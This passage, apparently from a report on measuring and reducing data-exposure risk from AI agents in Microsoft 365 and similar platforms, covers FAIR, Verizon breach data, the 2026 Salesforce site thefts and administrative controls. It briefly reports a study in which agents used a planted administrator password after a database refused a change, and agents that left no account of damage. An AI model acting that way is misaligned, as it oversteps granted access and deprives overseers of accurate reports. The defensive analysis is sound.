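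Step 4 is in the worst-case list because of the PocketOS token. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database and gave agents restricted accounts. The agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, mostly after the database had refused a change that was part of their task.

Recovery can also depend on how soon staff act. The database system ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, so *u* for that table may be 100% after seven minutes and zero after nine. Staff can't count on the agent to alert them. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting.

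These failure rates don't apply to commercial agents, since the models were small enough to run on a laptop. The recovery features would work the same way whichever model made the mistake.

### How this compares with FAIR

*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as one of the most established methods for quantifying cyber risk. The Open Group, an industry consortium, defines risk in its *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The standard counts errors as well as attacks as threats, so it covers agent failures.

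In FAIR's terms, *N* × *p* is roughly the frequency of threat events, *c* is the chance that one of them causes a loss, and *a* is one of several factors that affect the size of the loss. The largest difference is that FAIR measures loss in money. So does annual loss expectancy, a simpler method that *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) describes as the cost of a single loss multiplied by the number of losses a year.

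Converting exposures to money changes the worked example considerably. Suppose each failure that touches restricted content costs $4,000 in staff time. Suppose also that one failure in 50 leads to a $500,000 legal claim if all staff can see the content, and one in 500 does if only a team can.

| | Loose settings | Tight settings | Loose settings, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that touch restricted content | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
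| Average cost of each | $14,000 | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Expected cost a year | $350,000 | $12,500 | $35,000 |

With these invented harm values, tight settings reduce harm by a factor of 28 instead of 1,000, while the better model still reduces it by a factor of 10. Tight settings still help more, but their advantage is much smaller. The exposure formula treats a leak to 2,000 people as 100 times worse than a leak to 20, which is too much for most secrets.

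Under FAIR, analysts also should not rely on one number. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* tells them to enter ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from those ranges thousands of times and shows how the yearly losses vary. The loose firm's losses would average $350,000 a year, but in about 61% of years it would face no claim and pay around $100,000, and in the others it would pay $600,000 or more.

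A range can also be enough for a firm to act on. If *p* could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the loose settings produce between 5,000 and 500,000 exposures and the tight ones between 5 and 500. The firm can't say how many exposures to expect, but it can see that tightening the settings is worthwhile.

The Open Group objects to citing a worst case alone because that leaves out how likely it is. The objection is fair, and reporting the worst case with its rough probability, alongside the average, would address it. The group's standard also recommends separate scenarios for disclosure, alteration and loss of access, which supports keeping deletions out of the exposure formula.

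FAIR also assumes that its factors are independent, although *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* notes that researchers have extended it with Bayesian networks, which can represent factors that affect one another. FAIR counts a loss only once somebody observes it. If Tom the warehouse supervisor reads his colleagues' salaries and tells no one, FAIR records no loss, while the exposure formula counts him. FAIR is better for deciding how much to spend, and the exposure formula is quicker for comparing two settings.

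### The data an organization needs

The number of tasks should be in the vendor's usage logs, and the audience is in the sharing settings. The failure rate is much harder to find. For example, *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) points out that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't track how often AI models make things up.

A company can check a sample of its own agents' work, but the sample must be large if failures are rare. If reviewers find no failures in *n* randomly chosen tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tasks, the firm in the example could still have 25,000 failures a year. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tasks. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* suggests using the upper limit when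 in doubt, which is safer than assuming a failure is impossible because nobody has seen it.

The same sample gives an estimate of *c* if the reviewers know who was entitled to see what. Data on costs is even scarcer because, according to The Open Group, many organizations don't measure their losses when something goes wrong.

Drills can supply the remaining two numbers. To measure *T*, staff can have a test agent post a fictional secret and time how long it takes anyone to notice. A trial restore gives *u*, and it should cover user accounts as well as data. When Kaya and colleagues restored MySQL after a scripted mistake, the restore recovered the records but did not remove the extra administrator account the mistake had created.

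## What records of misconfigured business software show

A company that samples its own agents' work learns only about itself, and it has to run the agents for a while first. Businesses have misconfigured software permissions for decades, and several organizations keep records of the results. Few of those cases involved an AI agent, but they show how permission errors lead to harm, how long the errors last and who finds them.

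### Errors in Verizon's breach reports

The best-known record comes from Verizon, an American telecommunications company that collects cases each year from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers the year to October 31, 2025, and counts 22,625 confirmed breaches, more than any earlier edition. It classifies 1,750 of them as miscellaneous errors, in which someone inside the organization disclosed data by mistake.

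Errors accounted for 25% of breaches in Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), 12% in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) and 8% in the 2026 edition. (One passage in the 2026 edition gives the share as nearly 9%, but 1,750 out of 22,625 is 7.7%.) This decline does not by itself show that companies have become much more careful, because the share also depends on the total number of breaches. The table therefore adds the number of cases, using the 2025 total from a Verizon press release (2025). The first two error counts are estimates from the rounded shares.

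| Edition | Confirmed breaches | Share due to errors | Breaches due to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 25% | About 2,660 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 12% | About 1,460 |
| 2026 | 22,625 | 8% | 1,750 |

Between the last two editions, the number of error cases rose by about a fifth, but their share of all breaches fell by a third because the total nearly doubled. The total grew partly because Verizon gained contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which add many breaches but few errors. If the total had stayed at 12,195, the later edition's 1,750 error cases would have made up 14% of it.

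The earlier drop is harder to dismiss because the number of cases fell as well, so companies may have made fewer mistakes that year. But Verizon wrote in 2024 that the many cases of data sent to the wrong recipient were partly due to "contributor bias", the effect of which organizations supplied the data. If a contributor that handles many such cases sends fewer records the next year, the count falls even if nobody has become more careful.

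Miscellaneous errors also include mistakes other than wrong settings. The most common kinds in 2026 were misdelivery, misconfiguration and loss. Misdelivery is sending data to the wrong person, which is usually a slip rather than a fault in the settings. Verizon uses "misconfiguration" to mean putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls.

On the other hand, the error count probably leaves out many settings that helped an outside attacker, because Verizon counts attacks in separate categories. Verizon says many widely reported cloud breaches involving third parties in 2025 resulted from weak login protection or accounts with more access than they needed. Third parties were involved in 48% of all breaches, up from 30% the year before. The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often settings matter, and could be too high or too low.

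### Why an overshared file leaves no record

Verizon counts a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party, "not just potential exposure". Priya's salary spreadsheet, which 3,000 colleagues could open after one change to a site's privacy setting, was a potential exposure. The open permission alone could not have put it in Verizon's data, however long it lasted.

Copilot then showed the salaries to Tom, so there was a disclosure. Someone would still have had to notice it, decide that Tom was unauthorized even though the software gave him access, and pass the case to one of Verizon's contributors. Tom is the person most likely to know about the disclosure, and he has little reason to report himself.

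Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's 2026 edition, describes these steps as filters. Suppose a company notices one internal disclosure in 20, writes up half of those as incidents, and one write-up in 50 reaches a contributor. There would be 2,000 disclosures for every one in the data. These numbers are invented, but filters like these remove far more hard-to-notice cases than obvious ones.

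Data on the open internet is much easier for outsiders to notice. Security researchers look for it, and Verizon says customers often discover it by searching for their own names. No stranger can come across an overshared folder inside a tenant. The records include some internal cases, but only ones that somebody detected. The 2026 edition counts 766 breaches in which people misused their legitimate access, often by emailing work to a personal account so they could continue at home.

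### How long wrong permissions last

One of Verizon's research partners, which monitors the cloud accounts of companies that supply other companies, provided data on how long faults in those accounts stayed open. It took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions, counted together. It took about a month to fix half of the cases of missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

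The instruction to turn on multifactor authentication is clear, and an administrator can follow it without knowing much about the account. Removing a permission is harder because she has to find out whether anyone still needs it, and removing one that is needed stops somebody's work. Verizon asks what counts as an "excessive permission" and says it is almost impossible to make informed decisions about such permissions in large cloud services under normal time pressure.

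The eight-month figure is weaker evidence than the one for multifactor authentication. It rests on a sample of 354, compared with 7,513, and it doesn't separate permissions from passwords. It also comes from suppliers' cloud accounts, not shared folders. Monitoring had already found these faults, so a company that has never reviewed its old sites may leave them open for much longer.

Publicity may lead more companies to fix unsafe settings. In another dataset, 37% of organizations had an administrator account without multifactor authentication on a cloud infrastructure service. Only 14% had one on Snowflake, a data service, and Verizon suspects that most customers had learned from a well-known series of thefts from Snowflake accounts. If so, a fix can spread fairly widely once companies know exactly which setting to change and what happened to others that didn't change it.

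### The 2026 thefts from Salesforce customer sites

Companies use Salesforce's Experience Cloud to build public websites where their customers can, for example, read help articles or ask for support. In March 2026, Salesforce warned that criminals were copying data from sites that gave too much access to the guest user, the identity for visitors who haven't logged in.

If a company had let its guest user read contact records, anyone on the internet could request those records directly from the site's data service, even if the site's pages didn't show them. Salesforce's four layers of access checks could have blocked the request, but the company had left each of them open.

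The attackers found these sites by scanning. The security company Mandiant had released a free tool, AuraInspector, that helps companies see what their guest users can reach. The attackers changed it to download the data as well and ran it against large numbers of public sites. The group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters claims new campaign targeting Salesforce Experience Cloud sites*, said it had been exploiting such settings since September 2025 and began using Mandiant's tool only when it came out in January. If that is true, the tool made the search easier but wasn't necessary.

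The harm spread beyond the companies that had made the mistake. Salesforce says criminals often use data of this kind, such as names and phone numbers, for later scam calls. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, sent to the American brokerage firms that FINRA oversees, reports that ShinyHunters was using the stolen data for phishing, phone scams and extortion against firms' staff and clients. FINRA advised firms to treat anything a guest user could have reached as possibly stolen.

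Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. ITPro's *Salesforce issues customer alert as ShinyHunters group claims Experience Cloud breach*, citing The Register, reports that ShinyHunters claimed more than 400 websites and about 100 high-profile companies as victims. Another figure in circulation is 300 to 400 organizations. Aviatrix, a security vendor, repeats it as fact, but it should also be treated as the attackers' claim. An extortion group profits from looking successful, and 400 websites may belong to far fewer than 400 companies.

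Salesforce says no flaw in its platform was involved. It has an interest in saying so, but outside researchers who studied the same kind of exposure agree. The software gave guest users exactly the access that customers had configured, much as Copilot gives employees the access that their tenant allows. The product may still have made it too easy for customers to give guests too much access. The same concern had already come up in 2021, when websites built with Microsoft's Power Apps exposed private records.

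### What DIVD and Reco found

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a volunteer organization that looks for security flaws on the internet and warns the owners of affected systems. *DIVD-2026-00005* (Plasmeijer, 2026) describes its work on Salesforce sites, which began in February 2026 and included a large scan on March 10. More researchers joined in April to help review the findings, and the institute was still notifying organizations late that month. The exposed data has included customer records, support cases and documents, and Plasmeijer writes that "no exploit is required" to retrieve it.

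The case file doesn't include the number of sites the institute scanned or the number that were exposed. Those figures would be more useful than the attackers' claim because they would give the rate of exposure. Four hundred exposed sites would be 10% of 4,000 but only 1% of 40,000.

*The “City-Forum” Campaign* (Bachrach, August 2026) described another operation, which was copying records from both Salesforce sites and ServiceNow portals. Bachrach works for Reco, which sells software for monitoring these settings. All the traffic came from a single server. The targets included banks, telecoms companies, public bodies and security software companies. Logs at the busiest target recorded more than 560,000 events from that server, but these were mostly requests, so the figure is not a count of stolen records.

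An internet domain has pointed to the server's address since March 2025, but Bachrach says Reco can't tell when the scanning started, so descriptions of a campaign lasting a year or more are unconfirmed. The scanning was still running, and growing, five months after Salesforce's public warning.

The ServiceNow part is particularly relevant to agents because the attacker used the portal's own search function. ServiceNow's standard search of its service catalog first checks whether the person has logged in. The standard search of help articles doesn't, and relies instead on a rule that sets who may read each collection of articles. Every ServiceNow installation comes with a ready-made rule called "Any User", which also covers visitors who haven't logged in. Bachrach says that people attach this rule without realizing what it means, and someone could easily take it to mean any employee.

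The attacker also checked nearly every Salesforce site for a page where visitors could register themselves. A visitor who registers and logs in can generally see more than the guest user, so a company that had reviewed only its guest permissions would have underestimated what a stranger could reach.

Settings with similar names make these faults harder to fix. On newer Salesforce sites, an administrator who removes the "API Enabled" permission from the guest user could reasonably think she had closed this route, but a different setting controls it, so the data can still be exposed.

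### From a wrong setting to a theft

The evidence supports the conclusion that many organizations have wrong settings that stay wrong for months, so someone with an automated search will find many of them before anyone fixes them. The Salesforce thefts leave little doubt that such searches succeed. The evidence that wrong settings are common is less exact, because many cases are known but there is no count of all the sites that could have been exposed.

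Time and searching multiply each other. If a fault stays open for *D* months and someone who could exploit it looks in the right place *r* times a month on average, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about

1 − *e*<sup>−*rD*</sup>

Suppose a person would stumble on a particular exposed record once in ten years on average. Over eight months, the chance of discovery is about 6%. If a scanner checks the site once a month on average, discovery over the same period is almost certain, and even fixing the fault within one month would leave a 63% chance. Faster repairs work well when people find records only by chance, but when scanners check regularly, it is much better not to expose the records at all.

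### How far this applies to agents inside a company

An office agent also searches automatically, but it looks for material relevant to a request, whereas the Salesforce attackers copied whatever they could get. For an agent, *r* is therefore the number of times a month that someone who shouldn't see a file asks a question that retrieves it. If employees ask about pay 20 times a month and each question retrieves Priya's spreadsheet, the first exposure comes after a day or two on average. An overshared warehouse lease might not come up for years. Employees are especially likely to ask about pay, promotions and reorganizations, which companies also want to keep confidential.

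Wrong permissions probably last at least as long inside a company as on its public sites, because outside researchers can't see them and warn the company. Some evidence also suggests that internal permissions are loose. Verizon reports that in 16% of the organizations whose permissions its partners had mapped, an attacker with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of gaining control of a key administrator account or system. That figure measures what a determined attacker could do, which an agent writing someone's quarterly goals wouldn't normally try.

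Of the findings in these records, the size of the harm applies least to agent failures. A company that used the Salesforce thefts to estimate the cost of its agents' internal leaks would probably get a figure that is far too high. An agent that shows Tom his colleagues' salaries reveals them to one employee, while criminals can copy an entire customer database exposed by a guest user and call the customers.

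Settings also matter less for agents than these thefts suggest. A scanner copies everything the permissions allow, so the permissions determine nearly the whole loss. An agent may retrieve a salary file without mentioning it, and models differ greatly in how often they withhold such information. An agent might also find a way around a permission, which the Salesforce attackers did not need to do. These cases are also weak evidence about deletion, because the attackers wanted to copy the data.

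The lesson of the Salesforce thefts applies with little change, though, to agents that outside attackers can reach, because those attackers want the data and can keep trying. If an agent on a public website runs as a guest user that can read customers' support cases, a visitor might get them just by asking. Through prompt injection, an attacker can also reach an agent that works inside the company.

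### What records of agent incidents exist

Verizon's data can't yet show how often agents fail. Verizon sorts those responsible for a breach into outsiders, insiders and business partners, and none of these categories mentions AI agents. If an agent emailed a customer's file to the wrong address, an analyst would probably record a misdelivery by an employee. The data in the 2026 edition also stops at October 2025, so this year's agent failures can't appear before the 2027 edition.

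Verizon reports that employees' use of unauthorized AI services has become the third most common non-malicious insider action that its contributors' leak-detection software flags. Its share is four times what it was a year earlier. Some of that increase may reflect wider use of AI, since the share of employees who regularly use it on work devices rose from 15% to 45%. The company data that employees give these services is most often source code. In an agent failure, data often moves the other way, from AI to people.

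The Cloud Security Alliance's survey covers agents directly, but its finding that 47% of organizations had an agent incident in a year is self-reported. Answers to a related question, about agents exceeding their permissions, may include quite minor events. The organization's example is a purchasing agent that was meant only to suggest suppliers but emailed one for a quote.

The survey figure also can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents ran. If every organization had the same risk and incidents were independent, 47% with at least one incident would mean an average of about 0.63 incidents each. That would be one incident in about 16,000 tasks if each organization ran 10,000 agent tasks in the year, or one in about 1.6 million if each ran a million.

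The remaining evidence consists of individual cases, such as those at Meta, Replit and PocketOS, and counts by security vendors. The cases became public because a customer posted about them, a document leaked or the damage was too large to hide. They show what can happen and often which setting allowed it, but not what is typical, because agents that have too much access and do nothing wrong with it don't get reported.

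### The data that is missing

Incident records could help test whether settings decide how much harm a failure does, but they would have to include small failures as well as large ones. Each record would have to state what the agent could access at the time, who could see its output and how long it took someone to stop it. Researchers would also need the number of tasks that went well under the same settings. They could then compare companies that use the same agent with different permissions, or one company before and after it tightened them. None of the sources described here provides such a comparison.

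A company can start keeping these records itself, and it can estimate how many failures it misses in much the same way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that in one month leak-detection software flags 40 disclosures by agents, and employees independently report 10. If 4 disclosures are on both lists, the software caught 40% of those that employees reported. If it catches the same share of all disclosures, there were about 100, of which about 54 are on neither list.

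The true number is probably higher than 100, because the most obvious disclosures tend to end up on both lists. The method also misses almost all cases like Tom's, because the software records only an employee reading a file he has permission to open, and the employee doesn't report it. To find those cases, somebody has to compare what the agent showed people with what they were supposed to see.

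## Tightening the settings and checking that it worked

An administrator who discovers that 3,000 people can open Priya's salary spreadsheet can restrict access in minutes. Fixing thousands of such files may take months, and agents will keep searching in the meantime, so the order in which she fixes them matters. She also has to test the result, because a setting can be correct and still have no effect.

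### The order of the steps

*From Oversharing to Optimization*, by the Microsoft employee alexpozin (2024), describes three phases for introducing Copilot. In the optional pilot, a small group uses it with low-risk content. In the deploy phase, the company extends it to other staff while finding and protecting sensitive data. In the operate phase, the company keeps checking. *Foundational oversharing protection for Microsoft 365 E3 customers* (Stout, 2025) allows two to four days for the pilot and two to four weeks for deployment. That is probably too short for a large clean-up, since Verizon's data suggests that excessive permissions can stay open for months.

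Microsoft's deployment guide tells administrators to find risky sites, hide them temporarily, check that Copilot no longer shows their contents, fix the permissions, and then lift the temporary protection. Administrators set secure defaults after that. The table follows this order and adds three steps for agents that staff build themselves. The first two steps can start during the pilot.

| Step | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
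|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the widest access | Nothing yet | Everything |
| 2. Hide sensitive sites from agents | What Copilot and search can find | Who can open the files |
| 3. Remove all-staff grants | Who can open the files | Access through links and other groups |
| 4. Change the default link | Links that staff create from now on | Links they created before |
| 5. Expire old links | How long organization-wide links work | Old links that nobody uses |
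| 6. Limit who may share agents | How many people can run an agent | What the agent can reach |
| 7. Require end-user credentials | Whose permissions the agent uses | Everything the person running it can open |
| 8. Separate reading from publishing | Who can see an agent's mistake | What the agent shows the person using it |

An administrator could reasonably do step 4 first, because it is quick and staff create new links every day. Ke and Minasyan also schedule some secure defaults for day one, such as requiring a sensitivity label for each new site.

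For step 1, she needs the full permissions report, sorted by all-staff grants. The on-screen version lists only the 100 sites with the most users, but according to Microsoft, the downloadable file covers up to a million.

### Hiding a site or closing it

Restricted Content Discovery, which is off by default, removes a chosen site from Copilot and organization-wide search. Employees keep their permissions but have to know where to look, which restores some of the friction that protected files before agents arrived.

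Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* lists several limits. The control doesn't work on OneDrive, where Priya might have kept her own copy of the salaries. People can still search from within the site, and Copilot in Word can still summarize a document that someone has open. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach search and Copilot, so turning it on the day before a launch may be too late.

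Until late July, Copilot could also find files on a hidden site if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. Microsoft (2026) has removed this exception, though older guides still describe it. Office365ITPros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) expects little practical effect and stresses that the update changed only what people can discover.

Restricted Access Control is stronger because it limits who can open a site at all. The administrator names one or more groups, and nobody outside them gets in, even if somebody has overshared individual files. If *R* is the people in those groups, the readers of a file become

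(*D* ∪ *I* ∪ *G* ∪ *L*) ∩ *R*

where the letters in brackets are the direct, inherited, group and link permissions described earlier. One broad permission then exposes the file only to people who are also in *R*. Since late July, Microsoft (2026) has applied the same limit to search results.

If Priya's site had been limited to her six-person team, making it public would not have given Tom access. But the manager helping with the pay review would also have been locked out until someone added him to the group, even if the file had been shared with him by name. So the control suits payroll and board papers, which few people need, better than a busy project site.

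### Whether to restrict everything first

A company can hide only the sites it knows to be sensitive, or hide every site and release each one after checking it. Microsoft built Restricted SharePoint Search for the second approach. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, the feature limits Copilot and organization-wide search to a list of up to 100 approved sites, plus each user's own files, mail and chats and some files they have used or received directly. It takes effect within an hour and does not change anyone's permissions.

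However, Microsoft blocked new use of Restricted SharePoint Search after July 31, and the tool's last day is January 31, 2027 (*Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search*, 2026). Microsoft won't transfer existing settings, and it warns that content may become findable again if administrators do nothing. A company that still relies on the tool has about eight weeks to replace it. Moving to Restricted Content Discovery may require extra licenses (Berry, *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, 2026).

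Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* calls the retiring tool a "panic button" and advises against it, because staff lose most of what makes Copilot useful. Syskit sells software for managing permissions, so it gains when companies fix permissions instead, but the loss it describes is real. Suppose a company has 2,000 sites, 60 of them sensitive, and its administrators have identified 45 of the 60. If they hide those 45, agents can still search the other 15 sensitive sites, along with all the harmless ones. If they approve 100 harmless sites and hide the rest, agents can't search any of the sensitive sites, but they also can't search 1,840 harmless ones.

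Whether to restrict known sensitive sites first or every site at once depends mostly on how many sensitive sites the company would overlook. A company that keeps its confidential files on a few well-known human resources, finance and board sites should start with those. A hospital that has just merged with another and can't say which sites hold patient records has a good reason to restrict everything, as long as it sets a date for reopening sites. Most companies are probably closer to the first case.

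A company that wants to restrict everything now could turn on Restricted Content Discovery for every site, then turn it off for each site as reviewers approve it. But the control is off by default, so new sites would be findable until someone hid them, and a script would have to look for them every day. Microsoft also warns that overusing the control makes answers inaccurate or incomplete. Giving Copilot to fewer people at first avoids both problems, although those people can still come across whatever their permissions allow.

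### Removing all-staff grants

Hiding a site from Copilot may not hide it from other AI tools, but removing a permission limits both curious employees and every tool that checks permissions.

Administrators rarely know who needs a file, so the site's owner usually has to decide. An administrator can use the permissions reports to ask the owners of up to 100 sites at a time to review access, and Microsoft emails each owner about the specific problem shown in the report. Some permissions should stay, such as the one that lets everyone read the holiday calendar.

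Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns that these changes may affect people who relied on the broad access. It is safest to give named access to those who need the file before removing the all-staff grant. For Priya's spreadsheet, the administrator would add the manager by name, make the site private again, and then check the site's permissions for "Everyone except external users", because the member list doesn't show it.

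Microsoft's deployment guide also recommends disabling or restricting company-wide sharing groups for the whole tenant. Otherwise, another employee can recreate the grant the administrator has just removed.

### Changing the default link and expiring old ones

In 2023, the University of Tsukuba in Japan narrowed its default sharing link to people who already had access. It told users that they could still choose a wider scope and that the change did not affect anything they had already shared. It also warned that the default for files shared in Teams chats might change as a result.

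A file that someone shared in 2022 therefore stayed as open as before. The university didn't publish the number of wide links before and after the change, so the example shows what it covers but not how much sharing it prevented.

Expiry dates can close some of the older links. Microsoft introduced them for organization-wide links in March (*Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*, 2026). Nothing expires until an administrator sets a maximum number of days, which she has to do separately for SharePoint and OneDrive. Users can change the "recommended" value, so only the maximum enforces a limit.

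Existing links receive an expiry date only when someone next uses them. If an administrator sets a 90-day limit in January, an organization-wide link from 2023 that nobody opens will keep working indefinitely. If an employee opens it on June 1, it should stop working around August 30. To remove forgotten links sooner, the administrator can use Microsoft's data risk assessments to disable overshared links in bulk. The expiry rules don't cover hero links.

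### What labels can block

A sensitivity label marks a file or email with a category such as "Confidential". The label may not restrict Copilot by itself, but an administrator can add a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to keep Copilot from processing content with that label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, explains that such a policy neither grants nor removes permissions and does not protect unlabeled files. If Priya labels her spreadsheet but a colleague pastes the salaries into a new, unlabeled document, the policy protects only the original.

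Bertram also warns that the block doesn't cover citations, or files that a user drags into a prompt. A file called "Restructuring Final V3" could reveal something through its title alone. The rule requires Microsoft's more expensive E5 license or an add-on.

Another label setting stops Copilot from using a labeled file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook but leaves the file available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. A label can also encrypt a file and withhold the right to extract its text. This prevents Copilot from summarizing the file anywhere, but it also stops people from copying text out of it. Bertram recommends this kind of encryption for the few files that no machine should ever read.

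Microsoft plans to add two controls in January 2027. One would keep sensitive but unlabeled files and emails out of answers from its Cowork tool, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). The other would let administrators keep email from outside the company out of Copilot's answers, which should make prompt injection by email harder. Microsoft has already postponed the second control from July (Microsoft, 2026), so a company that was counting on it is still exposed.

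### Limiting agents that staff build

The remaining steps apply to agents that employees make and share. Sharing comes first because an administrator can limit it without breaking the agent for its maker. She could let anyone build an agent for personal use but require a review before they share it beyond their own team. The reviewer can check for common faults, such as an agent that doesn't require a login or that runs on its maker's credentials.

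Requiring end-user credentials takes more preparation because agents that run with no user present will stop working. The administrator should first list those agents and give each a service account that can open only what its job needs. For other agents, the change removes access that people had only through the maker's credentials. An agent can still find whatever its user can already open, which is why steps 2 and 3 come earlier.

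Separating reading from publishing means that no single agent can both read confidential files and publish to a wide audience. In a marketing department, one agent could read sales data and save a draft report to a private folder. A second could publish, but only from a folder of approved text, and only a person could move a report from one folder to the other. Neither agent should be able to call the other, or together they could still publish confidential data.

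The person who moves the report still has to read it, because the draft may contain confidential material, as in Cyberhaven's test.

### What tighter access costs

If the administrator hides a site that holds the current price list, a salesperson may get an old price from another file. The administrator can measure this effect by collecting 50 ordinary questions from staff and asking Copilot all of them before and after each change. If Copilot answered 45 correctly at first and answers only 38 now, she should move or reopen the content behind the seven lost answers.

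Delaying deployment also has drawbacks. Palmer reports that in CoreView's survey, three quarters of top executives had ordered a delay to Copilot, compared with 60% of managers. Among organizations that delayed or cancelled it, 73% said they did so because they feared it would surface confidential information. Many of them might have been able to start a small pilot just by hiding a few sensitive sites.

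Restrictions may also push staff toward unapproved tools. An employee who can't get an answer from Copilot might paste the file into a public chatbot, where none of the company's settings apply. buckleyPLANET's *Purview DLP Isn't Just Watching Copilot Anymore* (2026) points out that staff already use other AI apps, and Verizon found a sharp rise in unauthorized AI use, but neither source shows that restrictions are the cause. Staff may prefer other tools. A company could compare the use of unapproved tools before and after it tightens access. A quick way to request access would reduce the temptation either way.

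### Testing with marked documents

An administrator can test a control directly by planting documents about invented subjects and asking the agent for them as an ordinary employee would. Each document needs its own made-up name, so that any answer that mentions it can be traced to that file. The administrator should use test accounts with the permissions of different employees, such as a new hire and a long-serving one, because her own account may have access to far more than theirs.

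| Marked document | What Copilot should do | Can the employee open it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled file on a site open to all staff | Find it and use it | Yes |
| Confidential file on the same site | Withhold the contents | Yes |
| File on a site under Restricted Content Discovery | Not find it | Yes |
| File on a site restricted to a group she isn't in | Not find it | No |
| Confidential emails in her own Inbox, Sent Items and Drafts | Withhold the contents | Yes |

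For the test to count, Copilot has to find the file in the first row. If it can't, the search index may not be up to date yet, and Copilot's failure to find the other files proves nothing. Bertram also records an answer before the policy exists and repeats the same prompt afterwards. Syskit did this with a question about upcoming organizational changes. Copilot first drew on a confidential site, but a few days after Syskit turned on Restricted Content Discovery, it no longer used that site, although the tester could still open the document.

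The administrator should ask Copilot about each subject as well as each file name, since Tom asked about supervisors' pay and had never heard of the spreadsheet. If Copilot retrieves an exposed file for one relevant question in five, a test of ten questions will miss it about 11% of the time, and a test of twenty about 1%. She should also read the citations, because a file's title can appear there even when its contents don't appear in the answer.

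For agents that staff build, the same method needs a file that only the maker can open and a test channel that shows what the agent publishes.

### The February 2026 Copilot fault

In early 2026, some companies had labeled their confidential email and set a DLP policy to keep it out of Copilot, but Copilot Chat summarized some of it anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the fault through Microsoft's service notices. Customers first reported it on January 21. In a February 3 advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was rolling out by February 10.

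Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*. The affected messages were in users' own folders. Copilot could presumably read whole threads there, including other people's replies, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. England's National Health Service, which had posted the notice for its staff, said the contents stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed, TahawulTech reports. But TechInformed found no disclosure of how many tenants or emails were affected, or when the defect began.

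The direct harm was probably small because the ordinary permissions still worked, which is good evidence for using more than one control. If the company had left those emails open to all staff and relied on the policy alone, Copilot could have shown them to anyone who asked because of the same fault. Even with tight permissions, the fault gave Copilot more confidential text to reveal if an attacker manipulated it.

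Nobody could have found the fault by reviewing the settings, which were correct. Office365ITPros sent a confidential message about a fictional "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found the message but could not disclose the contents. The fix had already reached that tenant, but a few weeks earlier the same test would presumably have revealed the problem if it covered Sent Items or Drafts. A test that used only the Inbox would have missed it.

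### Configuration drift

Settings and permissions gradually change after someone has checked them, which is known as configuration drift. Staff share files, groups gain members, and employees change jobs without losing their old access. If staff create *g* overly wide grants a month and a review removes all of them every *m* months, the average number open at any time is

*gm* / 2

With 50 new grants a month and a review every quarter, an average of 75 grants are awaiting review at any time. Monthly reviews would cut that to 25. If better defaults reduced new grants to 10 a month, the average would be 15 even with quarterly reviews. Real reviews miss some grants, which then pile up, so preventing unnecessary grants helps even more than these averages show.

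Microsoft recommends running the full permissions reports every quarter and the reports on recent sharing every month. According to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, the sharing reports look back 28 days, so someone who runs them on the first of each month can miss up to three days. Running them every four weeks avoids the gap.

Vendors also cause drift. The July change to Restricted Content Discovery took effect without any action by customers and made hidden sites harder to find. The end of Restricted SharePoint Search may make hidden content easier to find. The administrator should therefore repeat the marked-document tests on a schedule, perhaps weekly for the most sensitive sites, and whenever she changes a setting or Microsoft announces a change to one.

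## Who should choose the default

An administrator can tighten her company's settings, but the vendor chose the defaults. If 10,000 customers each have to find and change the same setting, some will miss it. The vendor could change it for all of them at once, but that would lock people out at companies that wanted open sharing.

### Why vendors leave the choice to customers

Salesforce's *Share Securely with Guest Users* (2026) describes protecting data on customer websites as "a joint effort between you and Salesforce". Salesforce leaves customers to decide what guests may see because "only you know your site's business needs".

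A website for booking vaccinations shows why this is reasonable. The clinics' addresses and available appointments should be public, as the security company UpGuard points out in *By Design* (2021), while the patients' details should be private. Both are records in tables, and the vendor can't reliably tell which is which.

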